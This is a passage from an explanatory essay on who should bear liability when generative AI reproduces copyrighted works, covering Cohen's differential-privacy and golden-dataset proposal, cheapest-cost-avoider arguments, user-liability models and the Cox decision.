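Some people who ask for a character by name might also count as blameless. In the clean room, a person who typed "Yoda" and accepted the first result would be unlikely to copy the character, because a model that had never seen Yoda could not draw him except by chance. A person who pasted in a song's lyrics and asked for them back would be to blame, because the clean-room output would still be a copy. The Munich court similarly protected users who had supplied only a song's title. Cohen's idea of blame is narrower than the one in the indemnities, under which somebody who asked for Yoda probably should have known. He says a definition should err on the side of protecting too many users.

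### Differential privacy and golden datasets

To train a clean model, Cohen turns to differential privacy, a technique that limits how much including or leaving out any one item of data can change the probability of any outcome. It usually works by adding random noise. Leaving out an item can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance called δ (delta), where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number that sets the limit. With ε at 5, the factor is about 148.

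The limit applies to the trained model, so it covers whatever people later do with the model, however many prompts they enter. Near access-freeness lacked this protection.

But differential privacy limits the influence of one item at a time. If the AI company has 300 pictures of the fox, removing one hardly matters, because the model can learn the character from the other 299. Cohen therefore requires what he calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could include the cover of the Beatles album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Licensed adaptations count towards the limit too, because they could still lead a model to make unlicensed copies.

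A golden dataset normally stays golden because expiring copyrights only reduce the number of protected works, and nothing already in the dataset can derive from a work created later. An exception would arise if a court or legislature extended copyright to a new class of existing works.

The theorem combines these requirements. Let N be the number of copyrighted works that the dataset gives access to. If the dataset is golden and the training is differentially private, the method is (κ, β)-clean whenever

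κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The proof adds up the ways in which a blameless user might copy. The user's chance of copying a work outside the dataset is at most β, which accounts for the "+ 1". For a work inside the dataset, the clean room is missing only one item, so the chance of copying that work can rise from β in the clean room to at most e^ε × β + δ with the real model. Adding this bound for each of the N works in the dataset to the first β gives the formula.

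### How small the risk would be

The formula sets a demanding standard for large datasets. The table shows the highest risk it allows when δ is zero.

| Copyrighted works (N) | ε | User's chance of copying in the clean room (β) | Limit on the chance of copying with the real model (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5 | One in a million | None, because the formula gives more than 100% |
| 200,000 | 5 | One in a billion | 3% |
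| 20,000 | 5 | One in a billion | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 1 | One in a million | 5.4% |

A δ above zero can raise the risk considerably. With 200,000 works, a δ of one in a million would add 20 percentage points.

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion, but he hasn't measured it. He compares a person writing a wedding toast, who might accept a 10% risk of copying, with the novelist Stephen King, who might accept one in a billion. With 200,000 works and ε at 5, the formula requires a β of about 3.4 in a billion for the toast and 3.4 in a hundred million billion for the novel. The paper gives much looser limits of about one in a million and one in a million billion, but these do not follow from its formula. On the correct figures, only a user near the most careful end of Cohen's guess could write the toast within the 10% risk. The guarantee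 would not help King, who Cohen thinks could do without the model.

The actual risk may be much lower than the formula's result, which counts every work in the dataset as something the user might copy. A realistic photograph of a bird will never resemble Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat. If only 50 of the 200,000 works could resemble a cartoon fox, the same calculation with a β of one in a million would give the bakery's owner a risk of about 0.7%. Cohen suggests counting only the relevant works, but he has not proved a theorem for this approach.

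### Who pays under Cohen's rule

In theory, Cohen's framework could assign blame for a copy made with a differentially private model. The provider is at fault if the data was not golden, and the user is at fault if she was not blameless, so both or neither could be at fault. But nobody, including the user, can test blamelessness in general, since that would mean measuring what she would have done with a model that does not exist.

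Cohen's payment rule therefore uses only the half that people can check, which is how often the copied work appears in the training data. If it appears too often, the model provider pays for the infringement. Each side's experts can examine the data and testify about what they find. The provider can decide how much to spend on cleaning its data and how much risk to accept. It could also buy data from a supplier that promises a golden dataset and agrees to pay if that promise is false.

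The AI company would pay the studio's claim if its training data included hundreds of pictures of the fox. The bakery's owner would not have to show what she knew, keep her prompts, or explain why she had not searched for the picture. It wouldn't matter that she had changed the scarf. The design website would not have to pay, because the rule is about the training data and the website never had it.

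If the fox had appeared only once in the training data, the user would have to pay even if she was blameless. With a differentially private model, this should happen only to a very unlucky user. But an ordinary model can sometimes memorise a picture it has seen only once, and then the count would wrongly protect the provider. The rule therefore makes sense only if the provider trained the model with differential privacy, which the experts would also need to check.

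Counting is also difficult. An expert can easily find identical pictures, but deciding whether a fan's drawing or a photograph of a child in a fox costume stems from the original is partly a legal judgment. If the AI company kept poor records, there might be nothing reliable to count. The rule would then have to put the burden of proof on the company, much as the Chinese guidance does.

The rule also protects deliberate copiers. Someone who knew the fox, prompted the model until it appeared and sold T-shirts of it could make the AI company pay the damages, provided the training data contained enough pictures of the fox. Cohen presents the absence of restrictions on users as an advantage. A company might reasonably insist on an exception for users proven to have copied intentionally, as Google does. That would bring back some investigation of the user's conduct, but much less than a "should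 have known" standard requires.

Cohen's proposal concerns who ought to pay. No law requires this, so a provider would have to adopt the rule in its contracts or a legislature would have to impose it.

### Objections and Cohen's replies

The first practical problem is cleaning the data. Ordinary deduplication, which finds repeated or nearly identical items, is already a major challenge for large datasets. A golden dataset is much harder to make because it depends on what Cohen calls "squishy legal standards" and on works that may not be in the dataset. For example, two parodies of the same painting could break the rule even if the painting were not in the dataset.

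Cohen concedes that it is "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a foundation model, the kind of large general model behind most chatbots and image generators. He thinks one with tens of thousands of items would be expensive but feasible. A developer could commission new works, or license works from a supplier that recorded what each was based on. An imperfect dataset would still protect users against copying any work that met the condition.

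A dataset of that size might be enough to fine-tune an existing model, but this would not necessarily help the bakery's owner. If the base model had already memorised the fox, cleaning the fine-tuning data would not remove it, and she would receive the fox even in the clean room. She would then no longer count as blameless under the definition, although she had done nothing different. The guarantee would mean little unless the base model were clean too.

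Methods for near access-freeness can require a lot of computing power and may produce weaker models, and Cohen accepts that training with differential privacy has the same problems. He answers that it can still produce good results from tens of thousands of items, and that the theory has value even where it isn't yet practical. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it leaves out the large image generators that produce most of the disputed pictures.

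Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) raise another objection in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, arguing that privacy methods like these are both too strict and too lenient for copyright law. Privacy protects the content of data, whereas copyright protects only original expression and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone. Copyright law also encourages later authors to build on those ideas and, in some circumstances, to reuse protected expression, for instance under fair use. Privacy methods are too strict because they limit the influence of all this material. They are too lenient when many items in a dataset repeat the same protected expression, because removing one item leaves the rest.

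Cohen agrees with all of this but says he never tried to reduce copyright to privacy. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, not a definition of it. Someone can later improve conditions that are too strict, but conditions that are too lenient fail to prevent infringement. He requires a golden dataset to deal with repeated expression, and public-domain works don't need to be removed because only copyrighted works count.

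That answers the charge of leniency well. It answers the charge of strictness less convincingly, because a developer that adopted the method might make its model worse at lawful tasks, such as quoting a few lines of a poem in a review. Elkin-Koren and colleagues raise the same concern about companies using such methods to filter outputs. The payment rule avoids most of this problem because it applies only after somebody has infringed.

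The guarantee ultimately depends on people being able to avoid copying works they already know, even when they use a model that was not trained on those works. Cohen calls this the crux and admits, "I don't have a good answer." He believes he could use ChatGPT to make something wholly original, and notes that people encounter copyrighted works all the time without copying them. But people also copy without realising it, and nobody has measured how often they do so with a model's help. The bakery's owner is less likely than most users to copy this way, because she had never seen the fox.

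## Should the duty of care move to developers?

Under Cohen's payment rule, an AI company would pay because a copied work appeared too often in its training data, however careful the company had been. A duty of care is less strict, since it requires only reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The argument for giving that duty to developers has four steps:

1. The developer can find out what is in the training data.
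2. It can act on what it finds at a lower cost than users can.
3. Users cannot protect themselves.
4. So the developer should owe the duty of care.

The first three statements are about facts and the fourth is about what the law ought to do, so the argument also needs a principle to connect them. The usual one comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the law professor Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* traces to this book the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent it.

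Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, objects that Calabresi changed the central question of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Courts used to ask whether one person should compensate another, but Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general. Coleman also objects that Calabresi treated the cost of accidents as what mattered most about them, rather than the wrong done or the right infringed. In the bakery example, the studio complains that somebody used its fox character, and the shop owner replies that she did nothing wrong. Neither point depends on who could have prevented the copy most cheaply. If a reverse image search were free and always worked, she might have to pay under Calabresi's principle, although she contributed far less to the copying than the AI company did.

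Calabresi treated justice as a constraint on reducing costs, according to Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014), but the book contains very little about what justice requires.

### An illustrative comparison

Nobody has measured the figures this argument needs, so the ones below are invented. Suppose the AI company behind the fox licenses its model to ten design websites, whose customers together publish ten million pictures a year. One picture in 10,000 is an accidental copy, which makes 1,000 copies a year. Each costs an average of $2,000 in wasted printing, legal fees and losses to the copyright owner, for a total of $2 million a year.

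| Precaution (illustrative figures) | Yearly cost | Copies prevented, out of 1,000 | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $2m | $2m |
| Users run a reverse image search on every picture, at $1 each | $10m | 300 | $1.4m | $11.4m |
| Each website compares pictures with a list of characters, at $150,000 a website | $1.5m | 600 | $0.8m | $2.3m |
| The developer removes duplicates from the data, tests the model and blocks prompts that still produce copies | $0.8m | 700 | $0.6m | $1.4m |

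The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here. Users would spend $10 million on searches to prevent $600,000 of harm, because almost every picture they checked would be fine. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that a designer changes a product once, whereas users would have to be careful every time. The essay limits this argument to users' mistakes, because people can easily avoid acting maliciously, and a malicious user can adapt to whatever the designer has done.

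If one website served all the customers, it would need only one list, so the total would fall to $950,000 and the deployer would become the cheapest cost avoider.

The table also leaves out harmless pictures that the developer's blocks would stop. If the blocks wrongly stopped 1% of the ten million pictures and each refusal cost a user $5, the total would rise to $1.9 million, barely better than doing nothing. At 2% it would be $2.4 million, worse than doing nothing. A developer that has to pay for copies but not for refusals may well block too much, though this would lose it some customers.

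### What developers can find out

The first premise is about what a developer could learn about its training data, which is often more than it already knows. Midjourney said it could not confirm whether the studios' works were among its training images, and Stability's head of data strategy knew little about the older datasets. But both companies were much better placed to investigate than their users. A developer's advantage over users is therefore often its access to the data rather than its existing knowledge of it. A duty of care suits this situation because it can require a company to examine its data.

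If the problem is lack of access, legislators could instead require developers to let deployers and users search the training data, and leave the duty of care where it is.

Access to the training data would not help much with accusations that a model invents; for those, testing and users' conversations are more informative. Segal (2026) takes such evidence into account in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, which counts the ability to observe risks across all users as well as control over training data, model design and monitoring. A Stability employee noticed watermarks on about one in 20 architectural pictures, a pattern that a user with a single picture could not have seen. A deployer can also find such patterns if it keeps the logs.

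In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary*, Feng is more sympathetic to developers. Writing about German tort law, Feng argues that they may be unable to foresee a specific harmful output because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and its inner workings are opaque. For that reason, the AI company should not be expected to predict that a bakery would receive this fox, but it should still test whether the model reproduces characters that appear hundreds of times in the data.

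### Who can act most cheaply

The AI company has its greatest advantage over the design website before training, when it can still change the dataset. Lee and colleagues point out that removing a work from a dataset is fairly simple, because someone can search for it and delete it. Removing the work's influence from a trained model is an unsolved research problem, and retraining the model after every complaint would be unworkable. By the time the studio's letter arrives, the company's most practical option is probably a filter, which the design website could also install.

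*Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a short article from the Columbia Business Law Review, argues that AI companies are uniquely placed to prevent copying because they can filter and change their training data. According to the article, a model cannot quote a copyrighted book if the company removes it from the data. This is too optimistic, because reviews, fan sites and other books may quote the same passages, and the company would have to find those as well.

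Feng would place most of the duty of care on deployers. A company that builds a greeting-card service on a general model has narrowed what people will use the model for, so it can better foresee problems and check the results. It would have to act on complaints, but would have to search for infringements itself only if its service were especially risky. Feng's example is the platform in Hangzhou where users trained models on Ultraman. Developers that supply other businesses or release open models would, in principle, not have to act on complaints.

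The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reasons similarly about securities law. It argues that a broker using a generic AI model is much more likely than the developer to be the cheapest cost avoider, partly because the broker may have a compliance team. This argument is convincing for a brokerage, but less so for a small design website that cannot see the training data or change the model. Under Feng's exemption, the studio would have to write to all ten websites separately, while the AI company kept licensing the same model to an eleventh. Feng expects indemnities to fill some of the gap, but their many conditions make them unreliable.

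Segal warns against putting too much responsibility on whoever is closest to the injury. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system, or a loan officer who relies on a credit score, may seem to be the cheapest cost avoider but has no control over the risks built into the system. Segal would instead place liability on the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern those risks. This proposal is less of a break with Calabresi than Segal's title suggests, because it builds on later work by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, who looked for the best decision maker, the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. For the fox, the best decision maker is probably the AI company, at least if it supplies many websites.

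### What users can do

The third premise is too broad, because users know what they want the output for and where they will publish it. The shop owner knew she was about to print a thousand bags. If she had wanted the fox for one birthday card, it would hardly have mattered if it was a copy.

That knowledge would let users check only when it matters. In the invented example, suppose that 200,000 of the ten million pictures go on products for sale, and that copies among them cause half the harm. Checking only those pictures would cost $200,000 and prevent $300,000 of harm, so it would be worthwhile if nobody else did anything. If the developer had already taken its precautions, the same checks would prevent only $90,000 of harm, less than they cost. Whether a user should check therefore depends partly on how careful the developer was, which the user cannot see.

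In a 2005 economic analysis, Hay and Spier showed that when a product's users harm other people, making only the users liable can produce good results, but only if they can afford to pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops the assumption that users can see how much an AI company spends on accuracy. In its mathematical model, the company chooses that amount, and an expert such as a doctor decides whether to consult the AI system and whether to spend effort checking its answer. The doctor then chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may harm the patient.

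Making the doctor liable gives her good reason to check the answer and choose carefully, but gives the company no reason to improve accuracy. If the company is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may check too little, or may use the system partly to shift the blame. De Chiara and colleagues find that making users liable can be better only if it leads them to check. Once a system is accurate enough to need no checking, liability should move to the developer.

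They also suggest applying their model to copyright cases in which the user doesn't know whether an AI system has copied someone's music or code. The bakery's owner couldn't reliably check whether the fox was copied, so making her liable would prevent few copies. A law firm, however, can look up the cases a chatbot cites, so making the firm liable could prevent a lot of harm.

These results are theoretical, not based on data, and some pose problems for both sides. For example, when people become better at checking AI, the developer may make its system less accurate in response. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the user checked the answer. This would weaken the case for holding users liable regardless, but a court would need evidence of what the user had checked.

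Users have little chance of negotiating better terms of service. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, note that users seldom read or understand these terms, which can shift legal risks and eliminate whole grounds for suing. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, software companies have long disclaimed liability this way, and lawyers have struggled to say what a careful software developer would do. A duty of care would therefore do little for consumers if companies could remove it through their terms of service.

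### The case for narrow liability

In *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, Lyons (2026) argues that liability should generally fall on the party directly responsible for the harm. People can use AI, like a video recorder or an internet connection, for lawful and unlawful purposes. A company that risks enormous damages for its users' misconduct may decide not to build a useful product. Lyons therefore welcomes the rule in *Cox*, under which an AI developer is unlikely to be contributorily liable unless it designed or marketed its system for infringement.

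A narrow rule is also easier to follow. A developer can tell its staff not to advertise with other companies' characters, but it can't be sure how much testing a court will consider reasonable five years later. To be safe, it may refuse many lawful requests.

This uncertainty would hurt small companies most. The venture capital firm a16z warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that if people regularly won lawsuits over users' misuse of general-purpose tools, only the largest companies could afford to develop AI. a16z has a financial interest in the question, but Lee and colleagues see a similar danger for open models. If developers had to remove works on request, publishing a model's weights would be extremely risky, because a developer cannot add filters to copies that others have already downloaded. Lee and colleagues expect developers would then train open models only on public-domain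 or openly licensed works, or use very cautious training methods. Models trained on unlicensed works would be available only through closed services.

Another objection is that strictly liable developers would in effect be insuring people against injury and would pass on the cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that people could end up worse off even if AI became safer, because the extra safety might be worth less than the increase in their insurance costs. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that including insurance in the price can be reasonable for physical injuries, and proposes a scheme modelled on workers' compensation that would pay set benefits and replace lawsuits in state courts. He reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where either the developer or the adviser may be the one able to prevent harm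 at the lowest cost.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell raised similar doubts about older products. They compared the costs and benefits of product liability and concluded that the case for it is weak for a wide range of products (cited in Hylton 2013). A company that loses customers whenever its products hurt people already has a reason to make them safe, so the added safety from lawsuits may not justify their cost. Pressure from customers is probably weaker for image generators, because few customers can tell which model is most likely to give them a copy.

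These arguments are most convincing against strict liability and against making developers pay for deliberate misuse, and less convincing against a duty of reasonable care toward unknowing users. Lyons writes about misuse, but the shop owner asked for an original fox and used the website as its operator intended. Defenders of narrow liability can answer that cases like hers are rare, that a US court may reduce the statutory damages to $200, and that an indemnity could cover her. This would be a good answer if the indemnity did cover her, but the AI company's promise would normally cover only the design website.

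### Rules that reward ignorance

If liability depends on what a developer actually knows, the developer may prefer not to investigate. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* warns that such a rule encourages wilful blindness, but that imposing liability regardless of knowledge would burden innovation. A duty of care offers a middle course, because failing to investigate can itself be unreasonable.

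But a developer that checks its model for harmful outputs also creates evidence against itself, as Anthropic did when it built guardrails against song lyrics. Feng calls this the "Good Samaritan Paradox". Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms do not lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content, provided they act diligently and in good faith. Feng wants a similar rule for AI providers. It would have to protect only the search, because a developer that finds a problem and keeps selling the model should not be better off for having looked.

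### Four ways to place liability

Lee and colleagues wrote before *Cox* and did not recommend any one rule. They described four that American courts might adopt.

| Option | Who would be liable for the fox | Effect of *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for services or users | Nobody | None, since *Cox* did not excuse direct infringers |
| Liability for outputs only | The bakery's owner | Brings contributory liability close to this option |
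| Notice and removal | The bakery's owner, and the AI company if it ignored the studio's letter | Closes one of three legal routes |
| Infringing models | The AI company, for the model itself | None, because this is direct liability |

Lee and colleagues think the first option would be unstable, because companies could add AI to other products to launder copyrighted works. They admit the second could be unfair to users who receive copies through no fault of their own, and suggest indemnities as a remedy. Companies that aimed their services at infringement would still be liable. The fourth option would require developers to license everything they train on.

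Notice and removal is closest to a duty of care, but technically difficult, because a letter about the fox concerns pictures the model has not yet made, and each might resemble the character in a different way. Lee and colleagues think copyright owners might give AI companies whole catalogues to block, as they do with YouTube.

They saw three ways for courts to reach this option. The first was to treat the user as the direct infringer and the company as secondarily liable once it knew of the infringement. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court rejected knowledge as a basis for contributory liability, so this approach is no longer available for contributory claims. Second, a court could hold that a company's copying is fair use only if the company took reasonable precautions. Third, it could hold the company directly liable but order it to block only the infringements it knew about. *Cox* does not prevent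 either of these, because both concern the company's own copying, so something like a duty of care could still enter US copyright law.

### Prompts for users, training data for systems

In *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?*, Pager proposes separate tests for users and AI systems. A user is directly liable if the prompt was meant to obtain protected material from a particular work and the output contains it. The AI system is directly liable if the work was in its training data and the output is substantially similar. A court may infer from access and resemblance that the work was in the training data.

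If a user typed "Yoda" to get a picture of him, both the user and the system would be liable. Only the system would be liable for generating the bakery's fox, though the bakery owner might still be liable for printing it. If a user described a drawing so precisely that the model reproduced it without having been trained on it, only the user would be liable.

*Cox* does not affect Pager's proposal, because both kinds of liability in it are direct. The obstacle is the requirement of volitional conduct. Pager finds such conduct in assembling a library of works and making it available for users to copy. But the cable company in *Cartoon Network* had chosen which channels to offer, and the Second Circuit still held that its customers made the recordings. The Munich court's reasoning about OpenAI is much closer to Pager's.

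The proposal also leaves open who is liable for the "system" when two companies are involved. Here, the AI company assembled the training data, while the design website only offered the model to customers. The proposal imposes strict liability rather than a duty of care, so a developer that found and removed 299 of its 300 pictures of the fox would still be liable if the model reproduced the last one.

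### Penalties for staying in contact with users

Before *Cox*, secondary liability penalised developers for hosting their models, even though hosting can prevent harm. A developer that hosted its model could filter prompts, fix faults and ban repeat infringers, but this continuing relationship with users exposed it to claims that it had helped them infringe or failed to supervise them. A developer that released its model and had no further contact with users could rely on *Sony*.

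Courts could borrow the design-defect test from product liability, as the law professors Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed for copyright in 2007. A court would ask whether the company could have used a reasonable alternative design that reduced infringement without making the product much less useful. For AI, the test could also cover a company's practices, such as whether it tried before release to make its model copy protected works, and whether it banned repeat infringers. The standard would rise as safeguards improved, so a company might hesitate to invent a better filter for fear that courts would then require it.

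*Cox* removed much of the penalty for keeping a relationship with customers. Lyons reads the ruling as protecting services that do so, even if they could in theory monitor those customers. Vicarious liability still depends on the ability to supervise, so a developer that releases its weights and no longer supervises their use remains less exposed to it. But *Cox* also makes it very hard for courts to adopt the design test for contributory infringement, because leaving out a filter neither induces infringement nor tailors a service to it.

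Congress could still enact the test, and could protect companies from vicarious claims if they took reasonable precautions. That would give developers a reason to stay in contact with their users and use that contact to prevent copying. It would not protect the shop owner unless Congress also changed the rule on direct infringement. If the fox had appeared even though the AI company had taken every reasonable precaution, the studio could still win its case against her after losing the one against the company.
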